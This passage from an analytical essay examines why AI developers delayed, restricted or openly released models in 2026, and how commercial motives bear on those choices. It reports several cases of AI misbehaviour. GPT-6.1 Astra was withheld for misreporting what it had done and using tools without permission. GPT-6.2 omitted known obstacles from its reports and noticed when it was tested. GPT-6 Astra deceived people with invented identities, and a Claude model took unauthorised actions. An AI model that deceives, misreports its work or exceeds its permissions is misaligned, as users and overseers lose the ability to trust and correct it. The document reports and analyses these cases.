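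Testing during development could ease the conflict, because evaluators who already know a model need less time just before its launch. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups, including METR, for a first phase of such work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. If evaluators find a serious problem the week before a launch, the company will still have to decide whether to accept the cost of a delay.

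## When developers hold a model back

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up or postponed launches in 2026, citing safety. Waiting costs so much that a delay can be good evidence of caution, if the company would have earned more by launching. Commentators have instead suggested four commercial motives: publicity, a shortage of computing power, premium pricing, and protection from rivals who would copy the model.

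These motives would lead to different behaviour. A company that is short of chips would sell more widely once it had enough, and one that wants a premium would sell to anyone willing to pay it. A company that fears copying would keep its rivals from using the model at all. Publicity is the hardest motive to test for, because almost any announcement about a dangerous model attracts attention, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

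### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that general access would help attackers. It gave about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair important software first. These organisations shared up to $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model on general sale.

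In June, Anthropic followed the preview by releasing Fable 5 to any paying customer and Mythos 5 only to vetted users. It has kept this split in later versions.

A shortage of computing power probably affected the April decision. In a draft announcement that leaked in March, Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and promised to make it more efficient before any general release. But a price of $125 would on its own have limited demand, and Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid it. A shortage also does not explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted when Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, went on general sale.

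In June, Anthropic charged the same per token for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5. This counts against the idea that it restricted Mythos 5 to make it a luxury product, since a company with that motive would have charged more for it.

Fear of copying is a better explanation for holding a model back, since a model is hard to distil when only a few trusted partners can use it. Anthropic also wanted to keep some of Fable 5's abilities from competitors abroad. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its safeguards should stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. But Anthropic addressed these concerns by screening requests to Fable 5 while selling it to everyone. Fear of copying therefore helps to explain this screening more than the vetting for Mythos 5.

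Anthropic certainly gained publicity from describing a model that people could not have, but it did not invent the danger. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network from start to finish. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

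The best evidence for the safety explanation is that Anthropic kept vetting Mythos users after it had the capacity to sell Fable 5 widely, even though vetting did not let it charge a higher price. How much this improved safety depends on Fable 5's safeguards. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, pointed out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, they would have much the same model. The US government was already worried about such abilities. The week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

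In an August risk report, Anthropic also described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. A developer that withholds a model in this way loses sales and delays access for both customers and attackers, but its own research may speed up because staff can use the model to help build the next one.

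### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. According to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model.

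Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. A user who receives a false account of the work may never learn that the model went too far.

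News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had done. Zeff wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release, AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) used "cancels", and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) used "shelves". But the headline of AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) suggested a postponement, as did CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

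Customers never got GPT-6.1 Astra, so "scrapped" is accurate for that model, but the effect on OpenAI's product line was closer to a delay. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*), so it did not have to discard the most expensive part of the training. On 17 November, it released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

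An October launch would have come between 17 and 47 days before GPT-6.2. In the example where a model's income falls 13-fold over a year, a delay of that length costs between 12% and 30% of a year's income. OpenAI probably lost less, because customers could keep paying for GPT-6 Astra during the delay.

Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to excite investors and the public, and gave several reasons to doubt it. Investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also had to announce the decision the day before DevDay, its annual developer conference, when a company would most want a new model to show. The timing fits a bad test result better than a publicity plan, although Jain's interview did let OpenAI present the decision as responsible.

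The other commercial motives explain the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra even less well. OpenAI did not sell the model to selected customers at a high price. Fear of copying would also have been a reason to withhold GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model with stronger protection against distillation. A shortage of chips is possible, especially as *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results from fewer output tokens. But OpenAI could have managed a shortage with usage limits, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, instead of cancelling the launch and admitting that its model was deceptive.

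A stronger commercial explanation is compatible with the safety one. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, particularly for a business that gives it access to files and accounts. It often harms the developer's own customers first, and they can complain, sue or leave. In Commey's terms, the laboratory bears a larger share χ of this harm than it would if the model helped a stranger write spam. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and carmakers have commercial as well as safety reasons to fix brakes.

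GPT-6.2 makes it harder to judge how high OpenAI's standard was. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This resembles the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Mowshowitz thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because more capable models create harder problems.

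GPT-6 Astra was a low standard for comparison. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by inventing identities to deceive software developers. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last would have stopped GPT-6.1, but it would not show that either model was safe.

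Outsiders mostly welcomed the cancellation but objected that OpenAI had made the decision alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that people needed a way to find out how companies reach such decisions, and that independent bodies should oversee them. He also warned that training a model to pass the test it had failed might not fix the underlying fault. Jackson argued that even if OpenAI remained careful, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns because they were behind.

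### Three delays at Anthropic

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published an essay that disclosed three separate delays, which some press reports treated as one.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason Amodei gave | Length | Direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training of its next model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | A later start for a model that customers do not yet have |
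| General release of new frontier models | Programs that detect misuse were not good enough | Until they improve | Later launches and lost sales |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated | Less help for Anthropic's own staff |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) contains the passage on pre-training, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) contains the one on releases and internal use. Johnson quoted Amodei correctly but also reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks, when six weeks was the length of the pre-training delay. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) contains a similar mistake, although the article explained that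 the company had pushed back training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported the paused releases and the delayed training separately. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that customers could still use all the models already on sale.

Pausing a release reduces Anthropic's sales immediately, whereas pausing pre-training may raise them for a while, because Anthropic can use the spare chips to answer customers' requests. Anthropic loses income later if the next model then launches six weeks late. In the 13-fold example, that delay would cost about 28% of a year's income from the model, but engineers might recover some of the time in later stages of training.

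Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic had earlier paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

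Readers offered commercial explanations within hours. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, because they have only Amodei's word that pre-training would have begun in November. He also had a motive to publish good news about safety, since Anthropic had new shareholders and faced growing criticism from safety researchers.

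The movement of staff is better evidence that the pause is a real sacrifice. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and Nolan reported that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A pause that only followed the normal training schedule would not require these transfers. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected that an employee would expose the company's claim if it were false. Independent evaluators could also help check it, because Anthropic has given groups such as METR access similar to its employees'.

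Protection from copying was part of the stated reason for holding the model back, since better security for the weights protects both the public and Anthropic's most valuable property. Premium pricing does not explain the decision, since Anthropic cannot sell a model it has not trained.

The paused releases are harder to assess. If misuse detectors really were too weak, Anthropic gave up sales to avoid harm mainly to other people, which income alone would not explain. But Amodei did not name the models or say how many weeks each launch lost, so nobody outside can compare the cost with that of an ordinary engineering delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a more general version of this complaint in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just one-off decisions to slow down.

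### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the market open on the day of the essay, according to Nolan. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading. The rise alone does not show that investors reward caution, or that Anthropic announced the delay to raise its share price.

The rise is weak evidence for either conclusion. Both figures cover only early trading, and the shares were also moving a lot without such news. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and Reuters' figures imply they had recovered to about $91.50 before the essay appeared. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish what a normal daily change was.

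Investors had other things to react to. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them exaggerated, but they may have made the company look more valuable. Investors could also have welcomed the essay's news of lower spending on training, better protection of the weights, or legislation that would slow Anthropic's competitors. A proper study would at least subtract the movement of the whole market and compare many similar announcements.

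Even if the essay caused a rise, that would not show why Amodei wrote it. Managers do not know how a market will respond, and in September investors had seemed to dislike news about unsafe models.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the industry with an argument he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the aim is to get AI companies to compete on safety. He accepts that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom.

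*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the argument in more detail. It argues that several companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists, and that the danger depends heavily on how they build it. A careful company can influence the others if it is successful. It can publish safety methods for them to adopt and risk analyses that help the public supervise all of them. Its good practices also attract skilled staff. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

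Amodei also acknowledges that while staying in the lead gives a company more influence, it makes the whole field move faster. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delay of the first Claude is one such case.

Embedded evaluators may be an example of the race to the top. Anthropic committed to them in September, the same month Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. But OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents had attacked outside organisations, so it may have had its own reasons.

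In February, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities got too far ahead of its safety work. Semafor repeated an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In that case the least cautious companies influenced Anthropic, which is the race to the bottom Amodei wants to prevent. The November delays are also voluntary, and Anthropic could abandon them for the same reason.

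Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to lead a second race on safety, and that competitors respond by speeding up in both. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI first, but admits that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei thinks the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead. He likes the effect on recruitment, but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

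In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, calls the essay a step in the right direction. Its main disagreement is about how much time safety needs. The group argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate one. If China refused, the group would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the US lead.

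Lifland also estimated how much time each of Anthropic's measures would gain. The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

A second measure would gain more time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic kept to this rule throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland's model predicts that AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add about two months. These estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and the group calls its longer estimates highly uncertain. They still show why a delay that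 seems long to shareholders can seem trivial to people worried about catastrophe. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day rule to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The Center for AI Safety judged Anthropic more harshly in a statement it organised just before the company's stock-market debut. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). On this view, a company is not safe just because it is more careful than its competitors. The statement came before Amodei disclosed the November delays, but a six-week delay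 does not resolve the signers' objection, which is to Anthropic taking part in the race at all.

Amodei's critics mostly accept that companies copy one another's good practices, but they disagree with him about how much danger remains. A responsible leading company that sells a great deal of text and code may do more good than harm if careful engineering and a moderate slowdown can make advanced AI safe. But if safety needs many more years of research, that company leaves everyone less time to do it, however responsibly it behaves.

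Other critics object more to Amodei's commercial interest in a slowdown than to his reasoning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) called warnings about catastrophe Anthropic's marketing department and described its slowdown as a "moat", a barrier against competitors. This criticism applies better to an industry-wide slowdown, which could preserve Anthropic's lead, than to the six weeks when Anthropic slowed down alone, which gave its competitors time to catch up.

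### Delaying together

A company that delays a release alone can lose customers to its rivals. If all the leading developers delay together, none loses its place, and all can keep selling their current models. They might even make more money, since prices fall quickly mainly because better models keep arriving. A joint delay is therefore easier for companies to accept, but it reveals less about their motives.

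For the same reason, American competition law treats such agreements with suspicion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to postpone better products could be one. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that companies cannot justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

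On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had responded favourably to the essay.

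The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, alleging that competitors behaved similarly is not enough. Companies can also legally lobby the government together, even for laws that would limit competition, and much of Amodei's essay was a request for government action. But executives who announce that they will slow down if others do the same come closer to an agreement than executives who each decide alone. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit began and cited its own test results. Anthropic also presented its November delays as its own choice.

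Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows. Companies would not need to agree if the government set a waiting period for everyone, as Amodei proposed in November.

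## Why some developers give the weights away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can also sell the text the model generates. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon have all published weights anyway, because they had little text revenue to lose or expected to gain more in another part of their business.

### When a free model pays

Suppose a developer earns a yearly margin M from selling a model's text. If it publishes the weights, it loses a share a of that margin to other hosts and to customers who run the model themselves. The release is profitable if it increases profit in the rest of the company by an amount G that is greater than aM.

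Suppose that releasing a model's weights would eliminate 60% of what its developer makes from text. A company that makes $1 billion a year, all of it from text, would lose $600 million and have to make that much from new services. A cloud company that makes $100 million a year from the model and $10 billion from renting out computers would lose only $60 million, and it would break even if the release raised its profit from computers by 0.6%. A social network that offers its chatbot free has no text sales to lose.

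A developer also has less income to lose by releasing the weights as its model ages. In the earlier example of a 13-fold yearly fall, a model earns 78% of its first year's income in six months. A developer that sells access for those six months and then publishes the weights risks only the remaining 22%. It risks even less if a rival has already released something as good. A company can therefore afford to give away its second-best model while charging for its best.

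### Cheaper text for a company that does not sell it

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people will pay more for the other. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and language models complement that business because they power its chatbot and help advertisers write.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He wrote that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) the way it would for companies that sell closed models. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's model as its apps had depended on Apple's phones.

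Meta could have used Llama in its own products without publishing it, but publishing it meant that outsiders would build tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it. The licence protected Meta against its largest rivals by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. According to a 2025 court filing, Meta also took a share of revenue from some companies that hosted Llama, so it earned some money from text, though very little compared with advertising.

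### Customers for clouds and chips

Amazon released Ergo, a model for coding and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Paul (2026) reports in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* that the licence is free and lets companies modify the model and sell products that contain it. Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud for $3 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Fable 5.2's price.

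A customer who runs a private copy of Ergo instead of buying its text from Amazon still needs computers, and may well rent them from Amazon. The company has also kept the fastest way to run the model. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a new mode on Amazon's own Trainium chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Engineers optimised Ergo for Amazon's chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first.

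Ergo, the model Amazon gave away, completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's private coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud, so it can earn money from customers who find Ergo too weak.

### Developers and staff

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, did not at first need revenue from the text its models produced. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping models closed gave only temporary protection because competitors would catch up. He expected open release to attract talented engineers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open release, in translation, "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

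DeepSeek also sells text. In the Chinese business article *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*, 李 (2026) writes that published weights let developers check the model before they trust it, and that companies without their own chips then pay for DeepSeek's API. 李 considers this a good way to win users but a poor way to make money from them.

OpenAI had a similar interest in developers. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published its R1 model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence with no commercial limits. It presented them as a complement to its API, which customers still needed to use an OpenAI model that could read images.

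The larger gpt-oss model roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, on reasoning tests. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which produced better text. OpenAI therefore lost little revenue by giving the weights away, and it gained some developers who might otherwise have built on Chinese models.

A model's popularity among developers depends on more than openness and quality. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded open model in the world by August 2026, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Yet Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that Western open models were adopted far more than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. A Western company may therefore gain more from releasing a model than the model's test scores suggest.

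### Weakening the leader

When a free model matches a paid one, the seller of the paid model has to cut its price or offer something better. A company with few customers for its own text models loses little revenue this way, so it can hurt a leading competitor by publishing weights.

Companies usually describe this aim as spreading power more widely. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued against letting a few companies control powerful AI, which Fortune (2026) read as criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies and Google increasingly earn their revenue by controlling access to their best models, as eWeek reported in *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy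 is changing the race*. Both men's positions suited their employers.

In late 2026, open models were doing only limited damage to the leading developers. The Chinese company Moonshot sold output from its open model Kimi K3 for $15 per million tokens, while Anthropic still listed Fable 5.2 at $40. Free models limit what developers can charge for the abilities those models match, but customers were still paying extra for abilities they lacked.

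### Governments that want their own supply

The French company Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, systems that a country or organisation can control without depending on a foreign supplier. In October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model it had trained on European infrastructure. Mistral wrote that it wanted to give institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". After a US order shut off Fable 5 in June, European ministries had good reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw.

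A ministry that downloads the weights still needs chips, installation and support, and Mistral can charge for these. The Chinese developer Zhipu already earns most of its money in a similar way. According to 李, installing models on customers' own systems brought in 74% of its 2025 revenue, which totalled 724 million yuan (about $100 million).

Zuckerberg also appealed to national interest in his August essay, asking the US government to remove obstacles so that American open models could become the best in the world. European law gives developers a weaker incentive to release weights, because its exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

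### Royalties on open weights

Moonshot appears to contradict the simple formula. API sales made up more than 70% of its revenue in mid-2026, and it still published the weights of K3, its best model.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later, because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. On 27 July it published the weights, and hosting companies such as Together AI and DigitalOcean could then run K3 for customers on their own machines.

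Moonshot also wrote a licence that lets it charge larger hosts. A host with total revenue above $20 million over 12 months must negotiate a separate agreement, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技). In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, but some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

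A royalty can make releasing the weights profitable even if other hosts take some of the developer's sales. Suppose that a million output tokens cost Moonshot $9 to produce, so that it keeps $6 of its $15 price. If another host sells the same amount at that price and pays a 30% royalty, Moonshot receives $4.50 and has no computing costs. Moonshot loses $1.50 on each sale that moves to the host and gains $4.50 on each sale to a new customer. It profits overall if the host makes more than one new sale for every three it takes from Moonshot.

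The result depends on Moonshot's costs, which it has not published. If the tokens cost only $5 to produce, Moonshot would lose $5.50 on each sale that moved to a host, and the hosts would have to make more new sales than they took from Moonshot. But when Moonshot's chips are all busy, it can replace a customer who leaves with one who is waiting, so it loses almost nothing.

Most independent hosts charged about the same for K3 as Moonshot did, which is odd because their costs differ. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. A royalty might also keep prices similar, because it leaves hosts less room to undercut the developer.

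Lambert doubts that these licences matter much, because no court has tested them and many users will probably ignore them. But a royalty should be easier to enforce than a rule against misuse, because a large cloud company has to advertise the models it sells. The Caixin column *Kimi K3之后* (2026) suggested that China could use royalties instead of an official ban to limit the flow of its open models abroad.

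### Meta and Alibaba keep their best models closed

Meta began to change its position in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. It then offered its Muse Spark models only through its own products and API. In August 2026, it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. When it released version 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish that version's weights.

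In October, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Lambert ranked it about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A few days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is version 1.2 with more safety training. Muse Spark Open completed 28% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, less than half as many as Ergo.

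Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company released the model because it wants "everyone to have access to the best models", although its best model was by then available only from Meta. The licence also requires companies that make more than $20 million a month to reach a separate agreement before they use Muse Spark Open in their products.

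Alibaba also became more restrictive with its weights within four months. On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of what large companies earned from its next open model. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights.

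*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted Qwen4-Max's closed release with earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so the promise to open Qwen3.8-Max was closer to an exception. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat both Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests.

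| Developer | Main source of income | Leading model in late 2026 | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Text and code | Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | Text and code | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Wonder | Closed; weaker Muse Spark Open published |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| Moonshot | Text and code | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Mistral | Models and services for organisations | Mistral Large 4 | Open, with a custom licence |

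How much a company can earn as its model's only host is a better predictor of whether it releases the weights than how much it depends on text income. Meta and Alibaba depend less on that income than Moonshot does, but they have kept their best models closed. Both have large data centres of their own and now have models good enough to sell against the leaders'. Moonshot, which has a good model but too few chips to serve everyone who wants it, has released its weights. Mistral has less to gain from being the only host because its customers are paying partly for independence from any host.

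Six companies are too few to prove this. The strongest models may also be the most dangerous, so Meta could have kept Muse Wonder closed partly for safety. Companies can also change course in either direction. Mistral kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, when it began selling through Microsoft's cloud.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open weights is that the developer cannot recall copies and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, may be unable to monitor those on private machines. Private machines can now run very capable models. Muse Spark Open, for example, runs on two Apple desktop computers, so its users do not need a hosting company, which might notice abuse.

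Developers try to build the protection into the weights. Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused about 51%. At that rate, Large 4 would still fail to refuse about 34 of every 1,000 such requests. The rate also applies only to the model as published, before any retraining by an attacker. Meta recommends that companies add further safeguards around Muse Spark Open, but an attacker would leave them out.

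Supporters of open release answer that the danger should be measured against what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI made this comparison before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The test was sensible because it measured what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the weights as well as how the original model behaved.

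The same answer is weaker for the open models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot promised to publish its weights on 4 November, and Amazon listed it among open-weight models a month later. A general score does not measure the ability to do harm, however, and K3.1 Pro did worse on scientific computing tasks in Amazon's comparison, scoring 36% to GPT-6 Astra's 68%. But if an open model matches Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, Anthropic's vetting of users will have given defenders extra time only until that model is released.

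The best safety argument for openness is that outsiders find faults the developer missed. In 2023, Meta said that open access to models let people "stress test them, identifying and solving problems fast, as a community" (Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted the same year that it would become "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Outside testing finds real problems, but the developer can fix them only in a new version. Nobody has to install that version, so an attacker can keep the old copy and use the published fault.

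Releasing the weights also limits the power of any single developer. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive machines, so much of that power passes to the companies that can host it. A customer who fears losing access is still safer with several competing hosts than with one developer.

Developers cannot take weights back once they publish them, so the best time to look for dangerous abilities is before publication. Mistral first offered Large 4 as a hosted preview and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI had taken nine months to publish all of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Mistral can charge for API access during the preview without competition from other hosts, so a longer preview would cost it less than a delayed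 launch.

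## How selling text shapes the way models write

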